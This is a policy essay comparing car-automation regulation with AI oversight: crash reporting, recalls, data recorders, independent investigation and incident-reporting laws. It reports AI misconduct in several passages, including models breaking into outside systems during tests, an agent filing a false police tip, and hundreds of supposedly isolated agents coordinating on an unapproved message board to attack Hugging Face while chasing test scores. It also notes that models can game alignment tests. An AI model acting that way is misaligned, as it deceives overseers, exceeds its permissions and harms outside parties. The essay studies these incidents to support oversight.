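An engineer can describe the roads, speeds and weather that a driving system should handle. The description will have gaps, but a regulator can test the car against it, and the software can prevent the car from operating outside it. According to *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026), Waymo began with safety drivers in a fenced-off part of suburban Phoenix, which had new roads on a grid and predictable sunshine.

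Nobody can write a description like that for a model that people use for recipes, contracts and chemistry homework, but a company that builds a lease-summarising tool on the model can write one for its tool. An agent falls in between, because its developer can't predict the tasks but can list the actions available to it, such as sending email or making payments. Limits on use are therefore better suited to products and actions than to models.

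Miles are an imperfect measure of driving, but a mile is the same length for every company. An AI developer can count users, conversations, tasks or actions, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison between two systems. In this illustration, two agents do the same amount of work, but agent B splits it into smaller steps.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actions | 20,000 | 200,000 |
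| Harmful actions | 4 | 8 |
| Harmful actions per 1,000 tasks | 4 | 8 |
| Harmful actions per 100,000 actions | 20 | 4 |

Agent B does twice as much harm as Agent A for the same work, but its developer could truthfully advertise one-fifth as much harm per action. Measuring harm per task is fairer here, although people give bigger tasks to better models. A regulator could avoid some of the problem by counting one kind of event, such as payments. Without a common unit, a legal limit on failure rates would favor whichever company chose the unit that made its rate look lowest.

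### Harm that nobody traces

A crash leaves damaged cars and often a police report or an insurance claim. Many injury crashes go unreported, but researchers have estimated how many and can correct for them. Nobody has an equivalent estimate for harm from AI answers. A patient who puts off seeing a doctor because of a chatbot's mistake may get worse months later and never connect the two. Even one who does would have to show that they would otherwise have gone sooner.

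Some AI failures are easier to trace. A wiped database is obvious to its owner, and anyone can check years later whether a cited paper exists. A system that relied on complaints would therefore receive many reports of deleted files and few of delayed diagnoses, regardless of which did more harm.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends that policymakers use simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as well as evidence of harm already observed. That would help with harm that victims can't see, but a company can dispute a simulated injury more easily than a real one.

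### Attackers and copies

Publishing a successful prompt injection may give other attackers a method, whereas publishing the details of a crash in sun glare doesn't make glare more common. The AI developer may therefore need time to block the injection before publication.

The attacker can be an insider. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines how to govern AI while a model is answering requests, and considers four possible adversaries: the developer, the business running the model, the user, and anyone who modifies it. A business could, for example, lie about which model it is running.

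Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI at this stage, including identity checks, output filters and off-switches, and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products. These methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't a highly capable attacker. None was adequate against a state running the model for itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating for five.

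Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it. Outsiders can then study the model without the developer's permission, but the developer can't recall it. A carmaker knows how many cars it built, even if some owners ignore its recall letters, whereas an AI developer doesn't know how many copies of a published model exist. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards, and they can keep the old version after the developer releases a corrected one. Ansari's fallback of controlling the chips that run the models would do little about the chips people already own. The most reliable time to intervene is before the weights are published.

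### When a tolerable weakness becomes dangerous

Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above a certain speed, and this weakness is about as dangerous in a car's fifth year as in its first. Carmakers change their software, but an update doesn't make the car heavier or let it do a different job. A new AI model may have the same weakness as the old one but be able to do far more harm because of it.

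Suppose a model tries to get around a restriction in one task in 1,000 and succeeds in 1% of its attempts. The restriction then fails once in 100,000 tasks. If the developer halves the rate of attempts in the next model, but that model succeeds in 50% of them, the restriction fails once in 4,000 tasks, which is 25 times as often.

Between its first and second risk reports of 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend.

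METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the second rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and thought its evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. The review was fairly light, because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not redact anything.

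A model's limited ability is a good reason to accept it, but that reason stops holding when a more capable model arrives. METR (2026) had already relied on limited ability in May, when it assessed a different danger. It agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate, partly because the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", but other evidence showed that the model couldn't automate research and development in key fields.

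By June the limits were harder to find. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR still considered the catastrophic risk from July's models low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

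Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on those tests.

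An approval for one model should therefore not automatically cover the next. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Reusing an assessment saves work if the next model is only slightly better, but someone has to check how much better it is. A model can also gain abilities after release. Ansari points out that a fairly modest model can become a powerful agent when a business gives it tools and a lasting memory, or lets it use more computing power on each problem.

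It also matters who can change the limits. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A limit that a company can revise by itself is a weak check on that company, although companies need to revise rules when capabilities change this fast.

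### What an AI developer can do that a carmaker can't

Many AI models run on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. These models leave central logs, which people can search for failures that nobody reported.

After its models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other case as serious.

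Tesla, by comparison, couldn't identify every crash with FSD in use. But the January incident was in Anthropic's logs for about seven months before anyone noticed it, and METR's involvement helped uncover it. The search was also limited to Anthropic's own tests and training. Searching customers' conversations would raise a privacy problem, and Ansari compares a regulator monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance.

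A developer can change a hosted model for every user at once, or withdraw it within hours, without users installing anything. By contrast, in March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know which Teslas had received the update for poor visibility. Cloud companies can also add their own controls. Ansari reports that Google's Vertex AI platform logs prompts and answers for 60 days for certain powerful models, regardless of the developer's policy.

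Central control spreads mistakes just as quickly, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. It also doesn't ensure that anyone will notice a fault. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks.

### What researchers borrow from other industries

Researchers have looked beyond driving for models of AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but most of those also stress the idea's limits. Inspectors can track uranium much more easily than software, and nuclear materials have no close equivalent to a published model that anyone can copy.

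Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison is useful even where a policy can't transfer to AI. It gives researchers terms for describing rivalry between states, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows "what not to do". For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. But Hatz's review was likely to find the comparison useful, because it included only works that used the nuclear case to learn something about AI.

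Ansari considers three other industries closer to everyday AI use, which involves huge numbers of small transactions:

- Banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. This shows that checks on individual transactions are possible on a large scale, but it depends on intermediaries, so it suits hosted models and misses a model running on someone's laptop.
- Drug regulators collect reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale. They monitor the product as people actually use it and look for a few severe cases among many minor ones, a pattern that Ansari also expects from AI.
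- Aviation separates airlines, regulators and accident investigators, and invests heavily in learning from each failure.

Ansari finds each comparison partly useful but none a complete match. Ansari argues from similarities between the industries and doesn't show that the borrowed measures would reduce harm from AI. But the argument does suggest that a regulator could choose which industry to copy for each remedy, such as aviation for investigations and medicine for monitoring, without deciding which one AI resembles most.

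Outside access is one area where AI still falls short of these models. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate because a published method may help a competitor build a more powerful model, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

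### Is the driving record too weak to copy?

Regulation of driving automation has been slow, which is a reason to look elsewhere for a way to regulate AI. Missy Cummings asked a US Senate committee in 2016 to regulate AI in vehicles, and wrote in IEEE Spectrum seven years later that it still wasn't happening. She blamed industry pressure, exaggerated claims, and a shortage of people in government agencies who understood the technology. NHTSA has since pressed Tesla into a recall, but only after years of similar crashes. If AI regulation copied this system, the regulator might act only after several generations of models had come and gone.

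That is a good argument against copying the whole system, but a weaker one against studying it, because investigators often found out why a measure failed. Tesla's steering-wheel sensor was a poor gauge of attention, and missing mileage data undermined NHTSA's 40% figure. AI regulators can check whether they are about to rely on a similarly poor signal or incomplete data.

A measure that failed for drivers may still work for AI. Asking a person to catch errors works badly when that person is driving at 70 mph, but it can work well for a lawyer with an afternoon to look up citations. Hatz also notes that lessons from history are limited because nobody can rerun events with a different policy. For example, US regulators might have done better with the same powers and more engineers, but we can't test that.

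### Tests for a remedy

A remedy might pass the following tests for hosted models but not for published ones, or for payments but not for medical advice. It can still be worth having if the law makes clear which models or uses the remedy covers.

1. Can a regulator name the task or action it covers, and count how often that happens in the same way for every company?
2. Will it find harm that the victims don't notice or don't connect with AI?
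3. Will it still work against someone who knows the rules and is trying to get around them?
4. Does it apply again when a more capable model goes on sale, or when a business gives an existing one more powerful tools?
5. Can the developer still change or withdraw the product? If not, does the remedy take effect before release?
6. Can someone outside the company check the evidence and publish enough of it for others to judge?
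7. If the measure failed for cars, is there good reason to think that the cause of the failure is absent here?

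## Would crash reporting, data recorders and independent investigation work for AI?

A reporting system like the one for cars could work well for AI agents if developers had to search for incidents, not just report the ones they heard about. US carmakers don't have to search, and Ford took weeks to learn that two crashes in its hands-free mode had killed three people. Even so, carmakers' reports have led to investigations, including the one into Tesla's cameras.

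### How a crash report leads to an investigation

Before 2021, carmakers' regular reports to NHTSA were of little use for monitoring driving automation. They arrived every three months, left out deaths unless someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify cars with automation, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The agency issued the Standing General Order to get better information sooner.

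NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules. A company must report a crash on a public road if its Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and someone died, someone went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The company must report such a crash whether or not the automation is shown to have caused it.

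The company has five days to report after receiving "notice", which can be a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. It must report even allegations it hasn't checked. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA's staff look for patterns in the reports and compare them with police records, news stories and owners' complaints. If they suspect a defect, the agency can open a preliminary evaluation, upgrade it to an engineering analysis and press for a recall.

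NHTSA started investigation PE24031 from four crashes reported under the order. It had received Tesla's report of one of them, the fatal Arizona crash, on 27 June 2024, 112 days before it opened the investigation. The agency eventually counted nine low-visibility crashes, and it gives report numbers under the order for seven of them. Under the old system, it might have had to wait for someone to make a claim against Tesla.

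In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had submitted many crash reports, like the Arizona one, several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

US authorities have also punished a company for omitting information from its crash reports. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first reports to NHTSA. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and a separate $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

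### Changes in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The agency said the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although its own follow-up often took several days to begin. That is a fair reason, since four extra days make little difference to an investigation that lasts for years. Removing towing as a reporting trigger for Level 2 crashes matters more, because NHTSA now misses some collisions that were severe enough to disable a car but met none of the other conditions.

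In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in its new form, and explained why in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The order now covers 106 companies, and NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports of Level 2 crashes a year. It rejected requests to collect data on near misses and mileage, and to have the reports independently verified. It argued that the order is an early warning system, not a way to compare companies, and that verification would delay the warning.

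NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates, as it did with Tesla in July, but it can't recover near misses that nobody recorded. The order also runs only until April 2028, though the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

### Why Tesla filed 85% of the reports

By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports of Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. The next-highest carmaker had filed 99, and nine carmakers had filed fewer than ten each.

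Tesla makes far less than 85% of the cars with these systems. A study of nine other large carmakers found that more than half of their 2023 models had automatic lane centring and cruise control. Tesla's drivers may use automation more, and some systems may crash more often than others. But the NTSB thinks the gap between Tesla's share of cars and its share of crash reports is too large for differences between the systems to explain. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company over a mobile connection, and those data were the source for 83% of its reports.

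Ford had filed 35 crash reports, two of which possibly came from data sent by the cars. That data did not include whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later when NTSB investigators contacted it. The car in Philadelphia had automatically called 911 and sent crash data to Ford, but the data did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

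Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes a year. The first learns of 90 because its cars report crashes automatically, while the second learns of 10 because it waits for customers to call. The second would appear nine times safer in the public database, though both would have obeyed NHTSA's reporting order. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about this problem and says the agency has not adjusted the counts for how many cars a company has or how far they travel.

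Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit product-testing group, asked NHTSA to make companies responsible for identifying crashes if they have the technical ability to monitor their cars. NHTSA replied that "notice" already covers information from any source, in any form. That doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can accept information from every source without looking for any. The NTSB has recommended a more direct fix, requiring new Level 2 cars to alert their manufacturers to reportable crashes.

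The public also sees less than NHTSA does. A company can ask the agency to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of what happened. Some technical details may be trade secrets, but an outside researcher looking for a triggering condition needs all three parts. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same concern about how much people can learn from the redacted records.

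### What cars record before a crash

An event data recorder saves a car's speed, braking and other readings from the last few seconds before a crash. US law doesn't require cars to have one, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 models could record this data. In December 2024 the agency extended its standard for recorders from five seconds of data, taken twice a second, to 20 seconds, taken ten times a second. The standard doesn't require the data to show whether the automation was on.

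In the two Ford crashes, the BlueCruise module left investigators little or no data. In San Antonio it recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, but its hazard lights were still flashing after the crash. The data that the car sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before impact. In Philadelphia the module worked, but Ford had designed it to save only two seconds of data. NTSB investigators needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford had to get a special tool from a supplier to read the driver-monitoring module. Without that help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

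The European Union has required recorders in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. According to the NTSB, the recorders must capture the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system, which in practice includes Level 2 automation, for the 30 seconds before a crash. EU law requires carmakers to anonymise the data, and national authorities may use it only for accident research and analysis.

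The NTSB had asked for something similar in the US in 2017, after the Williston crash. It wanted the Department of Transportation to define the data investigators need, and NHTSA to require carmakers to record that data and to report crashes and miles driven in a standard format. In 2024 NHTSA planned to consider adding automation to its recorder rules, but dropped the plan in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB closed all three recommendations as "Unacceptable Action" and replaced them with new ones.

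### An investigator that can't give orders

The NTSB can criticise NHTSA because it is independent of the agency. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, in 1975 because a regulator's own decisions may be among the causes of an accident. In its 2026 report, the board called the inaction by NHTSA and the department "alarming".

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the US, but only selected road crashes. It can subpoena evidence and determines the probable cause, but it can't order recalls, impose fines or write rules. In April, the NTSB (2026) sent new recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford, and asked each to reply within 90 days. The law requires the Transportation Secretary to respond, but the Secretary can reject the recommendations.

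This weakness has some benefits, because a board that also wrote the rules would have its own past decisions to defend, and companies would have more reason to withhold information from it. But more than eight years passed between the Williston recommendations and their closure, so an investigator needs a regulator willing to act on its advice.

### What AI developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US law to require developers of the most powerful models to report safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with an incident-reporting law. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. The table compares these rules with the order for Level 2 cars. In the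 table, "operations" are the calculations used to train a model.

| | Level 2 cars | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | 106 named companies, some of which make only driverless systems | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Large developers above the same threshold | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline | 5 days from notice | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after deciding that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm |
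| Are reports public? | Yes, with redactions | No, but a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No, but a yearly state report | No |

The deadlines are similar, but the triggers are not. A carmaker has to report a crash that sends one person to hospital. In California, a "critical safety incident" has to meet one of four conditions:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
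- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, where "catastrophic" means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

An agent that wipes a company's only database meets none of these conditions. The fourth also depends on the developer's opinion of its own model. NHTSA avoided this problem by choosing triggers that require little judgement, such as an airbag deployment.

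The law is narrower than the system that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to California's governor in 2025. They proposed adverse event reporting to learn about harm after a model's release, since even perfect safety policies can't prevent all of it. They also thought existing regulators could often deal with the problems it revealed. A medical regulator, for example, could act on a pattern of dangerous dosing advice. But California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes and has no power to correct a model.

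The EU code has more useful categories. Developers who sign it agree to report serious incidents involving a model. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Developers also agree to send updates until they have resolved the incident.

### The false tip and the Hugging Face break-in

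Two events in July 2026 show how these rules work in practice. In the first, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

None of the AI laws would clearly have required a report, because nobody was hurt and a spam tip is far from a catastrophe. A stricter deadline wouldn't have helped either, because in California and the EU the deadline runs from when the developer finds out. Anthropic could have taken two months to notice the tip and still reported it on time. Ford was in the same position with its crashes, except that Anthropic already had the full record on its own computers.

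The police had the tip all along, but they could not tell that an AI had written it. A number plate can sometimes be used to trace a driver who hits a parked car and leaves, and agents could carry an equivalent. If an agent's web requests had to identify its developer and include a reference number, a website's owner could report strange requests and the developer could find the matching log.

The second event was more serious. Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

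SB 53 didn't cover the break-in, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The message board comes closest to meeting the condition about deceiving the developer, but OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the board showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047, a broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, listed a model acting without a user's request as a possible safety incident, but it also required an increased risk of severe harm.

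The EU code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches is a better match, but it is less certain whether the category applies to a model under test. Ansari cites research concluding that the AI Act covers systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but notes that nobody has worked out in detail what this requires once a model is running.

The gap in California's law quickly became hard to defend. In August, OpenAI itself said the SB 53 framework should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Other governments may copy the result. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements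 the law will affect AI governance across the US and abroad.

### Who should investigate an AI incident?

METR's investigation of the break-in shows how much an outsider can learn. METR could study the agents' messages to one another and their reasoning, whereas the NTSB had to use a single photograph to guess what the driver in Philadelphia was thinking. An agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it, but it is far better evidence than investigators usually have about a driver.

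But METR is a private organisation and can't demand anything, so it could examine only what OpenAI agreed to share. It called its investigation "brief". OpenAI had good reason to agree after a public break-in at another company. It would have had less reason to allow an investigation of an incident that outsiders hadn't noticed, and California alleges in its lawsuit that there were dozens of those.

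Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled partly on the NTSB. The US has since tried a similar board for major cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 with officials and industry experts as members. In 2024 it published a report that severely criticised Microsoft's security failures. But it could not issue subpoenas, some of its members worked for companies in the industry, and the department dismissed all of them in January 2025, while the board was investigating Chinese hacking of phone networks. Congress could protect an AI board from these problems by creating it in law, as it did with the NTSB, and by requiring it to employ full-time investigators.

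An AI investigation board would need to choose its cases, as the NTSB does with road crashes. It couldn't examine every agent that misused a web form, but it could investigate the few incidents that reveal something new, such as agents coordinating in secret. It would also compete for staff with AI companies, which pay far more than governments do, so it might hire organisations like METR to do some of the technical work under its legal powers.

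Those powers should include making a developer preserve the model. NTSB investigators had to test Ford's camera with a stand-in driver in another Mach-E. Someone investigating an AI incident with the original model and the logs could run the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. If the developer has deleted that version of the model or changed the tools it used, the investigator loses this advantage.

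### Reporting without blame

Another lesson from aviation is that people report more when their reports won't be used to punish them. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system in which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though this doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Similarly, lawyers can't use the NTSB's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators collected.

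Engineers at AI companies could benefit from a confidential reporting system, because they may see a monitoring tool fail long before the failure causes harm. The case for protecting the companies themselves is weaker, because a company may be weighing a fine against its revenue, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake risks a career. If reporting an incident protected a developer from being sued over it, the developer could release a carelessly made product and file a report each time it did harm. A better, narrower protection would reduce the penalty for breaking a reporting or safety rule when the company reports promptly, but leave injured people free to sue.

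NHTSA decided that reporting near misses in cars would be too much work. Near misses by AI agents would be easy to count, because the software that blocks a dangerous action can also log it. A developer could send a regulator the monthly totals without anyone writing a report. A sudden rise in blocked attempts to get past a login page would be a warning before any harm occurred.

### What an AI reporting law would need

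The law should define an incident as an event that a developer can recognise without deciding who was at fault. For agents, these events could include getting past a login or payment page without permission, running code on a stranger's computer, permanently deleting data, or contacting the police or another emergency service without being asked. An allegation that someone died or was treated in hospital should also count, as it does for cars.

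These triggers suit agents better than chatbots, because harm from bad advice is hard to trace. Doctors are more likely than developers to notice it, so a system that collects reports from hospitals, closer to the one for drug side effects, would find more of this harm.

A law also has to limit the paperwork. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes about two hours. At that rate, reporting each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's scan flagged would take 18.4 million hours, a year's work for about 9,200 people. The order for driverless cars limits the work by requiring reports on serious crashes within five days and on minor ones once a month. An AI law could do the same, but replace monthly reports with automatic totals for the least serious events.

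Companies that run models on their own computers should have a duty to search their logs. A regulator could measure how well they search by planting harmless test incidents in the logs and counting how many each company finds. If a company finds 60 of 100 planted incidents and also reports 30 real ones, the true number of real incidents is probably nearer 30 / 0.6 = 50. This correction would be rough, because planted incidents may be easier to find than real ones, but it would keep a company from appearing safe just because it didn't search. NHTSA has no such correction for Ford and Tesla.

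Developers would need to record similar information for anyone to compare their records. The NTSB's list of what Level 2 cars should record is a good starting point.

| What the NTSB wants cars to record | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Whether the system was available | Model version, instructions, and the tools it could use |
| When it was engaged, or refused to engage | Start and end of the task, and whether the user had turned off approvals |
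| Alerts to the driver | Permission prompts, and how the user answered |
| Faults in the safety systems | Actions that a monitor blocked, and times when the monitor wasn't working |

Much of this describes the agent's actions, so a developer could ease the privacy problem by keeping it without keeping everything the user typed. A car's recorder protects privacy by saving only the moments around a crash. That alone isn't enough for an AI log, because someone may discover the harm months later, after the developer has deleted the evidence. One compromise would be to keep the record of actions for a year or two, delete conversations much sooner unless something triggers a review, and let investigators open only the records connected with an incident.

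None of this would cover a model that someone runs on their own computer, because the developer has no logs. The most a law could do is require reports from businesses that use such models in their products, since those businesses at least hear from their customers.

Investigators should have a legal right of access to the logs, the staff and the preserved model without the company's consent, and the company should have no veto over what they publish. If an incident reveals a new way to hijack agents, investigators could publish the cause immediately and the method after developers have had time to block it. The law should set a deadline for publishing the method, because otherwise a company could keep it secret until the flaw is fixed, and prompt injection may never be fixed.

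## Would recalls, performance standards and limits on use work for AI?

Recalls and limits on use could work better for AI than they have for cars, because a developer can change or restrict a hosted model for every user within hours. Finding out whether the change worked is harder. Tesla had installed its 2023 Autopilot fix in almost 99% of the affected cars by the end of 2025, but NHTSA had still not said whether the fix was good enough.

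### The Autopilot recall

A US carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, tell the owners and offer a free remedy, but it doesn't need NHTSA's approval for the remedy. On 12 December 2023, more than two years after NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars and sent them a software update. In its filing, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy.

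| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers can switch off the steering by accident while the cruise control stays on | An optional setting that makes both switch off together, so the car slows noticeably |
| Autopilot works away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as stop signs, on those roads |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
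| Drivers stop supervising | A one-week suspension after three or five lockouts, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The one-week suspension from Autopilot is the strongest of the changes. George McGee, who had 23 lockouts in the three months before the Key Largo crash, would have been suspended several times. But none of the changes made the car better at recognising a stopped or crossing vehicle, and drivers could still use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for.

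NHTSA opened an inquiry, RQ24009, into the remedy for recall 23V838 on 25 April 2024. It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five in which the driver had apparently switched off the automated steering by accident. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened the inquiry, lists no injuries from these crashes.

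Those 20 crashes prove that the update didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. NHTSA had put 216 of the crashes reported between August 2022 and August 2023 in the same three groups, or about 17 a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall is fewer than five a month. That looks like a big improvement, but the count was preliminary, Tesla often reported crashes months late, and some cars didn't get the update until well into the period. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars with and without the update so that it could calculate crash rates per mile.

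NHTSA's tests gave clearer grounds for concern. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers could find no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. On cars already on the road, the setting that prevents accidental steering cancellation was off by default, and drivers could change it while driving. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Philip Koopman said Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". According to Insurance Journal, Tesla says Autopilot is for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. Tesla said the same before the recall, when attentive drivers could have avoided many of the crashes.

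NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had predicted what share of crashes each change would prevent, and whether it had tested the changes on people. Ideally, a regulator would have these answers before two million cars get an update. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had sent out updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and crashes in high-speed turn lanes without making them part of the recall. A company that fixes a safety problem outside a recall doesn't have to publish how many cars have the fix.

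Tesla has to report how many cars have received the fix in a recall. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 cars in the first quarterly report and 2,007,492 by the end of 2025. Recalls that require a visit to a garage rarely reach as large a share of the affected cars, but these figures don't show how many crashes the fix prevented. NHTSA extended one of Tesla's deadlines to 28 August 2024, and by early December 2026 the agency appeared to have published no conclusion.

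### One fix that held and one that did not

Software fixes can work. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation into unexpected braking that covered 695,000 Teslas, citing the low hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had released an update in early 2022. Reports fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), in Chinese. Some owners may have got used to the braking or stopped complaining, but that is unlikely to explain a 99% fall.

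On the day NHTSA closed the case, it also asked Tesla whether reducing false braking had made the cars miss more real hazards, as part of the questions about poor visibility. A recall that fixes one failure should therefore include a test of whether the fix has made the opposite failure more common.

Waymo's school bus recall went worse. Its robotaxis stopped for school buses but sometimes drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo owns the cars, so it could update all of them before filing the recall in December 2025, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records. Texas authorities had asked it to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

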